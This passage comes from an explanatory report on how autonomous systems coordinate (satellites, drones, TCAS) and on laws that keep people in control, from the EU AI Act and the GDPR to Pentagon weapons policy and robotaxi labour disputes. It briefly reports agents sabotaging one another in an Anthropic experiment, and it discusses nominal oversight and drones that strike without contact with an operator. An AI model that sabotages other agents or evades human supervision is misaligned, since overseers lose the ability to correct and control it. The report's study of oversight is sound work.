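An incident in September 2019 showed that this contact between operators could fail. The European Space Agency (ESA) and SpaceX had exchanged emails in late August about a possible close approach between ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and a Starlink satellite. The estimated collision risk was about 1 in 50,000, and neither side saw a need to move. Over the following days, the estimate rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX later said a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing later messages. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September.

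The satellites were easy to steer, but the operators had no agreed rule for which one should move, so they depended on staff reading their messages. Moving both without coordination could also have been dangerous, because the two manoeuvres might have cancelled each other out.

Some operators have since agreed on such rules. In 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would stay on course. For other satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX typically divides responsibility by time. The passing satellite's operator may act well ahead of the encounter, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter approaches. This resembles the planned handovers in Scerri and colleagues' model, with another company in place of the supervisor. SpaceX can still act if the first operator does too little or nothing, and neither side needs to contact the other about every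 move.

Operators can also upload their satellites' predicted paths to Space-Track.org, a US military website, where the 19th Space Defense Squadron checks them for conflicts. SpaceX reports that many operators upload nothing, leave out contact details or announce manoeuvres too late for a check. Some uploaded paths have been physically impossible. SpaceX says Chinese and Russian operators are especially hard to coordinate with. If it cannot reach an operator in a high-risk case, it moves its own satellite.

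SpaceX has an interest in this account because it wants the regulator to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors. But its figures show how one-sided the arrangement is. Other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months, excluding cases covered by agreements that divide responsibility, while a single Chinese satellite prompted 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres, about ten a day.

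Always giving way requires no negotiation, but it works only if the other satellite keeps to its predicted path. De Selding notes that Amazon and at least two Chinese operators are also building large constellations. If two fleets both give way automatically, each plans its moves from a forecast that the other's moves may invalidate. They would then need something like TCAS's tie-break, and no international body has made one compulsory for satellites.

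### Drones that book their airspace

Drones have more options than satellites because they can change their route, height or departure time. Designers therefore do most of the coordination before take-off. NASA describes drone traffic management as a network of automated systems that different organisations run and connect through software interfaces, outside ordinary air traffic control.

Each operator's software describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, with entry and exit times for each, and checks these blocks against other operators' plans. If one drone is booked to use the air above a car park from 10:00 to 10:02, and a competitor's drone is due to cross it from 10:01 to 10:03, the competitor's software can delay its flight by a minute or route it around the car park. This does not require information about what either drone is carrying. During the flight, the software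 checks that the drone keeps to its plan, and the drone's own sensors provide a last defence against a collision.

The delivery companies Wing and Zipline share airspace around Dallas in this way. Zipline told The Robot Report that before such systems, operators sometimes called or texted each other about nearby flights. Coordinating by phone works only when there are few flights.

Reserving airspace only separates drones whose operators take part. Helicopters and light aircraft may not have filed a flight plan, and some carry no equipment to broadcast their position. The proposed US rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would require drones to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. In some circumstances, aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. DroneXL (2026) calls this the most contested provision in the proposal.

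The provision simplifies the drones' task by making pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position responsible for avoiding them. A drone can easily respond to a broadcast position, but it needs more elaborate sensors to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. However, a small drone is almost impossible to see from a cockpit, so a pilot can hardly give way to it. The right of way determines who is at fault after a collision but doesn't make either side better at preventing one. Exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas would limit the danger. The FAA has also considered a phone app that would let pilots broadcast their position cheaply, but it judged the research too immature to put into the rule (*Drone Integration Concept of Operations*, 2025).

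### How many drones one person may oversee

The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. The agency had published the proposal in August 2025 and missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026. The final text had been under White House review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the legal deadline was 7 December. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that until the rule takes effect, most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

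Flying several drones at once also requires a waiver, and the permitted number varies. Crosby's *20 Drones, 1 Pilot* (2023) reported that the FAA had allowed one pilot at the drone company Matternet to control 20. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) sets a limit of six drones for Zipline's delivery operations until September 2028. A second *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows the company ten until July 2027, but only in areas closed to outsiders and not for paid deliveries.

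The companies save less labour than you would expect from these numbers. When Zipline has ten drones in the air, it must also post enough observers to watch at least two miles of airspace around each one. The observers warn the pilot of approaching aircraft, because the pilot must make sure the drones give way. The limits are also only permissions, so they don't measure fan-out. A pilot allowed to fly six drones might be able to handle twelve, or might struggle with four in a sudden storm.

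Part 108 would bar a company from assigning a flight coordinator, the person who oversees the drones and intervenes if necessary, more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. It would set no general limit on the number of aircraft per coordinator. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

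A flexible limit makes sense because some drones need more attention than others. But the company has a financial reason to set the limit high, and the average workload would justify doing so, which makes the emergency condition the more important part of the test. If a storm forces 30 drones to land within five minutes, the coordinator has an average of ten seconds for each. An inspector should ask what the drones do without any help in that case, because whether 30 is a safe number depends on it.

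### Time, actions, standards and responsibility

| | Airliners with TCAS | Starlink satellites | Drones with shared flight plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 15 to 35 seconds | Usually hours or days | Minutes or more before take-off, seconds in flight |
| Possible actions | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Stay on course or change orbit slightly | Change route, height or departure time |
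| Common standard | Compulsory worldwide for large airliners | Partial, with voluntary sharing of predicted paths | Shared software interfaces, with US certification proposed |
| Who carries responsibility | Crew must follow the advisory, airline must train them | Each satellite's operator | Remote pilot and a named manager under the waivers, the company under Part 108 |

Lack of time was the deciding factor only for the airliners. Two crews and a controller cannot discuss a plan in 35 seconds, so TCAS would be useless if a supervisor had to approve its advisories. Satellite operators generally have time to talk, but they automate because the choice is routine. The drone companies gain time by settling conflicts in advance, but their flights must then keep to a plan.

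A common standard matters most when the two sides have different owners. Two TCAS units exchange the same messages and apply the same tie-break even if competitors made them. SpaceX can write any rule for encounters between its own satellites, but it can't impose that rule on another company's satellite, and its report to the regulator mostly lists the difficulties that result.

Aviation rules assign responsibility differently. The rule after Überlingen left pilots with the duty to act but removed much of their discretion about what to do. Part 108 would shift responsibility from the individual pilot to the company, which chooses the software and the staffing. Neither the flight coordinator nor the operations supervisor would need a pilot's certificate, so the person watching the drones may have less training than a pilot, which makes the company's own training more important. Disputes about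 removing pilots from airliners raise different issues, because TCAS leaves the pilots in the cockpit.

### What open-ended agents could borrow

Agents built on language models could use a booking system like the drones'. A programming agent could reserve the files it intends to change, and a second agent that needs those files could wait or work on others. This would prevent some of the clashes in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, where agents often read each other's messages too late.

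But a booking guarantees less in software than in the air, where two drones that never occupy the same space at the same time cannot collide. Two agents that never touch the same file can still produce incompatible programs, for example if one writes dates with the month first and the other expects the day first. No simple measure of distance would detect such a conflict. Designers would have to specify the date format and everything else the two parts share in advance, or test the combined program.

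A tie-break also helps only with some disagreements. It works for aircraft because neither crew minds whether it climbs or descends, as long as the other does the opposite. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program in different languages, a rule that favoured the lowest serial number would have stopped the sabotage, but it would also have overridden two of the three users' instructions for no reason those users would accept. Such a rule is much better suited to choosing between two open meeting rooms than to deciding which of two customers gets the last hospital bed.

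The Überlingen collision shows that when a person supervises agents that already coordinate, an instruction to one agent can defeat a plan that depends on both, even if the instruction is sensible on its own. A supervisor therefore needs a command that changes or stops the joint plan, and every agent needs a rule, set in advance, for whose instruction prevails.

When a machine and a person give conflicting instructions, the machine's need not take priority. TCAS deserves priority over the air traffic controller because it measures the relevant distances and the controller has no time to add anything. With a disputed refund or a medical referral, the person may know something that none of the agents can measure, and there may be an hour to consult them.

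### Problems that were too hard to automate

Airliners, satellites and drones make autonomous cooperation look easier than it is, because regulators and companies deploy systems only after finding a workable simplification. The collision-avoidance system TCAS II tells pilots to climb or descend. Engineers planned a successor, TCAS III, that would also have told them to turn left or right, but abandoned it because the equipment could not measure the direction of other aircraft accurately enough. Anyone who studies only the systems in service will see the vertical advisories that succeeded but miss the failed attempt to add turns.

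The same selection happens within a deployed system. Zipline's delivery drones must stay clear of clouds, avoid open-air crowds and fly preplanned routes inside a fixed boundary. Under its other waiver, flights must stop as soon as it is safe if an outside aircraft enters the area or the satellite positioning signal fails. These precautions are sensible, but they keep the hardest cases out of the safety record. Years of flights without an injury would be good evidence for allowing more flights on the same terms, but only weak evidence for letting the drones cross a packed football stadium.

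## Laws and treaties that reserve decisions for people

Regulators may let agents with a good safety record do more, but some laws require human involvement however well the agents perform. These laws may require a person to make the decision (a human in the loop) or only to be able to intervene (a human on the loop). Others require only that a person answer for the outcome afterwards. Under such a rule, a delivery robot could travel unwatched, but someone at the company would have to account for a collision.

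Official texts often mix these requirements, and a phrase such as "human oversight" does not show which of them applies.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state".

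This rule mainly requires that a person be able to intervene, without requiring anyone to approve each output. The system's supplier has most of the responsibility, and must build in the controls or specify measures for its customers to take. Article 26 also requires customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium scans 60,000 faces in the hour before a game and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, producing 60 false alarms. If two people each spend two minutes checking every alarm, the checks take 240 minutes of staff time, equal to four people working for the whole hour.

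Where EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from it. A wrong match can do the most harm in these settings, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the Commission write separate safety requirements for it. Delivery robots may well count as machinery, in which case Article 14 would apply to them only indirectly.

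### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU data protection law known as the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of a loan is a typical case.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

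A person must take part in every decision unless an exception applies. When the exception is consent or a contract, a person need only be available to those who object. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 loan applications a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 3,300 hours, but if only 3% of applicants ask for a review, the work takes 100 hours.

Lawyers long disagreed about how to read Article 22 of the GDPR. It can be a prohibition or a right that the individual has to exercise, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is only a right, a company may automate a decision until somebody complains. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it is a prohibition, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court also held that an automated credit score can itself be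 the "decision" if a lender draws strongly on it. That makes it harder to comply by adding a final check by a clerk who nearly always follows the score.

The wording of Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed to restructure it as part of a wider package of amendments, but the digital rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change. A Council vote due on 29 June 2026 was then delayed because of disagreement about the package, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

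### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Its operator may exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to use it, and then take no part in the individual attack.

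The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats argued that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings. A single standard can then cover both a gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile and a drone that circles for hours. But the vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the military has broken the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision kept the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it.

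The directive does reserve one decision for named officials. Three senior leaders must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Because they approve the weapon rather than each attack, one approval can cover thousands of later attacks. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires fresh approval. The directive bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

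Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target equipment and not people. This exemption closely matches the technical limits, because a supervisor would have no time to approve each shot in such an attack. Operators must still be able to switch a system off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator, which is effectively a safe default.

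A rule that a person must choose the target can be hard to apply once the target moves. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original order still covers each tank or whether the swarm is now choosing its own targets.

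Operators may keep more control than the policy requires. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision to attack. The military could relax this restriction without building a new drone.

### The 2026 changes and the dispute with Anthropic

Pentagon planners have begun to describe a smaller role for people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine. In the revision, planners expect a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and they add that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that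 the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so both this reply and the doctrine's description of the future can be true.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but the published text still appears to be the January 2023 version.

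The memorandum followed a dispute over whether an AI company may reserve decisions for people by contract. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It also blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

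Allowing "any lawful use" restricts autonomous weapons less than it may seem to, because US policy bans no type of them. Anthropic's terms would have added a prohibition that the directive lacks. A supplier has some claim to set such terms, since it knows where its model is unreliable. But voters did not elect the supplier, and a commander cannot plan around software that a company might withdraw during a war. The White House sided with the commander in its memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year.

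A supplier can still decline to sell, but it can no longer expect to supervise how the military uses its model once the military has it. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, after the fact, for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but that clause does not cover mistaken strikes.

### Nuclear weapons and the talks in Geneva

The clearest promise to leave a decision to people concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons. Such decisions are so rare that a state can keep someone on call for them at all times, so the staffing problems of delivery robots hardly arise.

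The statement is not a treaty. It does not define control or provide for inspections, and it covers only the decision itself. If warning software wrongly reports an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond still makes the decision, but with false information. US policy had already gone further in 2022, when the Biden administration's nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

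For other weapons, governments have only agreed to write rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they gave experts two years to draft a text on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the text will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement after five years. The UN had aimed for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

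Definitions cause much of the difficulty. A rule requiring approval of every target would prohibit some weapons that a rule requiring "appropriate" judgment would permit. Until the drafters choose between such standards, the Geneva decision cannot be classified as any kind of rule.

### Supervision removed in stages

A regulator can also start by requiring a person to make the decision, then relax the rule as evidence comes in. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's software may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other skin products. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

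The early stages provide only limited evidence about how often the software makes mistakes. If the physician found none in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 cases with no mistakes found, the limit would fall to 0.6%. Both limits hold only if the physician notices every error. If physicians caught only half, roughly the share reviewers caught in one of the Magentic-UI studies, the limits would double.

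A weekly sample is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week. Each week's sample has an 18% chance of including a mistake, so the first one would appear after five or six weeks on average. Patients treated before then would already have used the product.

That delay is easier to accept for acne creams than for most medicines, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The short list also limits how much harm the software's mistakes can cause. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug with irreversible side effects, even if the software's error rate were no higher.

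The number of patients is also a weak reason to move to the next stage unless the number of errors is considered too. To allow supervision to increase again, a regulator needs to decide in advance how many errors would bring back prior approval, and the company needs enough physicians on call to provide it.

### Whether oversight rules protect people

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that such rules can do harm when people cannot do what the rules require. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without people, some required that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Research on how people use algorithmic advice gave little reason to expect these requirements to work. People tend to defer to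 bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse.

Green's main concern is the political consequences. Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags claims as fraudulent, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The office overcomes the objection by promising that an official will review every flag, and it buys the software. But the official approves nearly every flag. The office now uses a tool it might otherwise have had to reject, and when a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office and the supplier can blame the official.

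Green would therefore require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and that the proposed supervision works in experiments. The public would review this evidence before the agency could adopt the system. Mitchell and colleagues make a related complaint that rules for AI agents list what supervisors must be able to do but rarely consider whether they can do it at each decision.

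Much of Green's evidence comes from officials who receive a score or a recommendation, such as judges deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. It applies less directly to a supervisor who only has to stop a robot visibly heading for a crowd. If an agency drops a weak safeguard but keeps the algorithm, people may end up worse off, so Green's argument supports removing an oversight rule only if something better replaces it.

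In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and set out four conditions for it to be effective. The supervisor needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The delivery robots' supervisors already needed authority and information. They also need self-control and the right intentions, which can fail even when the equipment works. A supervisor near the end of a shift may be too tired to concentrate, and one who earns a bonus for each request closed may approve detours as fast as possible. Article 14 deals fairly directly with controls and information and touches on self-control when it mentions automation bias, but it doesn't mention bonuses.

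On this account, evidence that officials approve almost everything is a reason to ask which condition was missing before giving up on supervision. Sterz and colleagues can explain why a supervisor with 40 robots might fail, but their conditions have no thresholds, so a regulator would still need experiments to learn whether 20 is few enough. If no affordable number of staff meets the conditions, their view and Green's lead to the same conclusion.

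### The value of a named decider

Having a person make a decision may be worthwhile even if the decision is no better, because a person can be held responsible for it. Someone refused a loan can ask a named official for reasons, challenge those reasons and appeal to the official's superior. The bank can discipline the official for carelessness. Software can produce an explanation, but punishing it would be meaningless. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and that there may be no such person when an autonomous weapon kills.

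The value of reserving a decision for a person depends on whether that person has a real choice. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes operators who take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas these operators end up protecting the system's reputation.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor with enough power, information and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. An official who has 15 seconds per case and cannot see the file lacks these things, so adding that official's name to the decision makes it neither better nor more accountable.

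Accountability does not always require a person to approve each case. An executive who decides that five people can supervise 200 robots has time to think, access to the figures and the power to choose otherwise. After a collision, it may be fairer to question that executive than a supervisor who had a minute to respond. A law meant to make someone answerable for harm can name the person who approved the system and its staffing, and leave routine decisions to the agents. This does not satisfy people who believe that a machine should never make certain decisions, such as whether to kill, because their objection does not depend on whether someone accepts responsibility.

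### When the law requires more than people can do

None of these rules sets a workload. The table shows what each one leaves to the organisation or government that has to follow it.

| Rule | What people must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to override and stop the system | How many systems one person may watch, and how fast they must react |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | How long each person must look |
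| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in the decision, or review it on request under some exceptions | How closely they must examine the case |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons, and operators exercise "appropriate" judgment | Whether anyone approves a particular strike |
| US–China statement | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how to verify it |

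An organisation can therefore comply on paper with far too few people, and it may also fail to fill the posts it has created. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI, but only three were filled by February 2026, when the department was building more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) took these figures from a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which also surveyed officials from ten of the projects. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, though the guidelines recommend continuous monitoring. Ten projects cannot represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

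*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests for Article 14 that regulators can use to look for such gaps, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but an inspector has to stage failures during an ordinary shift to learn whether a supervisor of 40 robots presses it in time.

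If the test shows that the staff cannot cope and the operator cannot hire more, the operator can slow the system down. Suppose a city applied the two-person rule to every detour. If each person spent 1.2 minutes on a request and was busy no more than 70% of the time, five supervisors could handle 87 requests an hour instead of 175. The company would have to run only about 87 robots or make its robots wait longer at barriers. Slowing down works only where waiting is safe, so it would not help a ship under missile attack.

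Narrowing what the system does keeps its speed but removes the actions that need a person. The delivery company could confine its robots to streets with a second pavement, so they never need to use the road. Utah narrowed its pilot to a few skin treatments, and the Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons excludes human targets. An operator that narrows its system gives up some customers or missions and has to keep checking that the excluded cases stay out.

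In some cases, slowing a system or narrowing its task cannot make human supervision possible. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio contact. During such a flight, the operator cannot comply with a rule that a person must be able to intervene. The operator could program the drone to abandon the attack when it loses contact, but jamming would then stop the drone, which was built to work despite it. If the rule is applied as written, the remaining choice is not to deploy the drone in that role.

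Forbidding an agent to decide can lead to worse results when no person is available. An army may lose soldiers because it kept an autonomous weapon in storage, and a patient may go untreated because no doctor was free to approve a prescription. Legislators who find such harm unacceptable can change the law openly and say which decisions they now leave to machines. If they keep the rule but tolerate nominal supervision, people bear the risks of automation while believing that someone is checking.

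## Labour disputes and surveys about removing people

Legislators sometimes keep a person in a system for reasons that have little to do with supervision. Keeping an operator in a self-driving truck might prevent a crash and also preserves a job, and supporters often make both arguments together. In California, the legislator who introduced a bill on driverless deliveries argued that a human operator could step in during emergencies and that up to 3 million transport-related jobs were at risk, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 33* (2025).

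Disputes like this one mix three claims that call for different evidence. The first is that the machine is not safe enough, which a fair comparison of crash rates can answer. The second is that someone must be accountable, and the law can make a company pay the fines and carry the insurance without requiring anyone in the vehicle. The third is that drivers should keep their jobs. A good safety record only strengthens this claim, because companies will replace drivers sooner when the machine works. A rule requiring a person on board appeals to people who hold any of these views, but they may disagree about when the rule should end.

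### Driverless trucks in California

California banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more for about a decade. Governor Gavin Newsom twice vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in such vehicles. The Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, sponsored the first bill. Supporters cited safety and jobs, while technology companies and chambers of commerce cited growth and technical progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). In his second veto message, included in CARB's *2024* (2024), Newsom pointed out that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He denied that the state had to choose between protecting workers and leading in technology.

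A third bill, AB 33, would have required an operator in vehicles delivering to homes and businesses, including light vehicles that could already run without one. After five years, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would have reported on safety and employment and recommended whether to keep the requirement. A good crash record might therefore not have been enough to end it. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, but LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate's inactive file that September.

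The DMV then lifted the ban itself. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law. Remote staff must meet licensing and training standards, and companies must direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

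Neither side had much evidence about driverless heavy trucks on California's roads, because the ban had kept them off. The DMV received 824 collision reports about self-driving vehicles in roughly the first five months of 2025, none involving a death. The reports did not include severity ratings, and a crash rate can't be calculated from the count without the miles driven. Peter Finn of the Teamsters based his argument on Waymo's robotaxis, citing the San Francisco blackout and blocked emergency crews. William Riggs, the San Francisco engineering professor, replied that human truck drivers fall asleep or drive while distracted. Both points are true, but neither shows whether driverless trucks crash more or less often than trucks with drivers.

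The test mileage will provide only a little evidence that the trucks are safe. If a company's trucks drove 500,000 miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as one every 167,000 miles, at the 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about every 20 months. Most of the assurance has to come from the structured safety case that the DMV also requires.

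In August 2026 the Teamsters sued to overturn the new rules on procedural grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026). A state agency must do a full economic assessment if a rule would cost or benefit the state more than $50 million in a year, and the union says the DMV did not. The DMV had put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, as Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

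The union's estimate counts what driverless truck companies would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. The union's legal case therefore depends on how much the industry would invest, though its public case is about how many jobs would be lost. The complaint says the rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers, and Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* adds a similar number of self-employed drivers. The Los Angeles Times puts the number of freight truck drivers employed in the state at more than 130,000, so the number of people at risk is uncertain.

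Eyal Cohen, who runs the driverless truck company Humble Robotics, does not think self-driving trucks will replace human drivers soon. Riggs expects new jobs in maintenance and fleet operations, but these would not necessarily go to the drivers who lose theirs. AB 33's author complained that the industry had offered no clear plan for retraining those drivers or moving them to other work.

The court had not ruled by late August. If the union won, the DMV would have to study the economic effects and consult the public, but it could then adopt the same rules again. Delay could still matter because a new governor takes office in 2027, and one of the candidates, Xavier Becerra, wrote in March that "Trucks still need drivers."

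### A person in every robotaxi

In Minneapolis, supporters of the "human monitor" ordinance spoke more openly about jobs. Council member Robin Wonsley said it would protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers and keep them "on a level playing field" with driverless taxis, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. The monitor would have earned at least the minimum wage. Such a rule removes the companies' saving on labour, but it doesn't guarantee that former drivers will get the monitor jobs or earn as much in them.

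Opponents had stronger safety evidence than in the California dispute. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. A resident also cited Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The institute's president said the finding applied only to operation "on a limited scale", and Waymo was still only testing in Minneapolis. The supporters' best safety argument concerns stalled cars. After the San Francisco blackout, staff had to retrieve dozens of them that a monitor with a steering wheel could have driven away at once.

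Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the day after the vote. In his letter, quoted in CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, he wrote that a monitor would take away the benefits for riders who prefer to travel without a driver. Disabled residents had testified that drivers cancelled rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and others feared assault. If monitors could not cancel bookings, those cancellations would not return, but passengers would still share the car with a stranger.

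According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), Frey also objected that the ordinance ignored liability, insurance and emergency response. By his account, the city would have put a person in each car without settling who pays after a crash. He compared the drivers to elevator operators, whose work disappeared as technology changed, but the comparison does not address what a city owes such workers.

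On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, but it needed nine votes (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The day before, Wonsley had said that protecting workers was "the entire basis" of the ordinance and promised another resolution on rideshare jobs if the override failed. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of jobs, safety and disabled access first, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

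Boston councillors also proposed a study in 2025. Their ordinance would have barred driverless taxis until the city had examined the effects on drivers' employment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Even after the study, it would have required a human safety operator in every car, whatever the results. An advisory committee with seats for four labour organisations would have recommended whether to allow the cars at all, Reason (2025) reported. The Teamsters (2025) campaigned for the ordinance at city hall, calling driverless vehicles a threat to public safety and livelihoods.

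The unions had more success with the state government. In spring 2026, the Massachusetts governor dropped a provision to legalise driverless taxis from an economic development bill after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026, citing the Boston Globe). The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state, and a Harvard transport specialist described unions as "a pretty substantial voting bloc." The decision is evidence of the unions' political strength and did not require a finding on whether the cars were safe.

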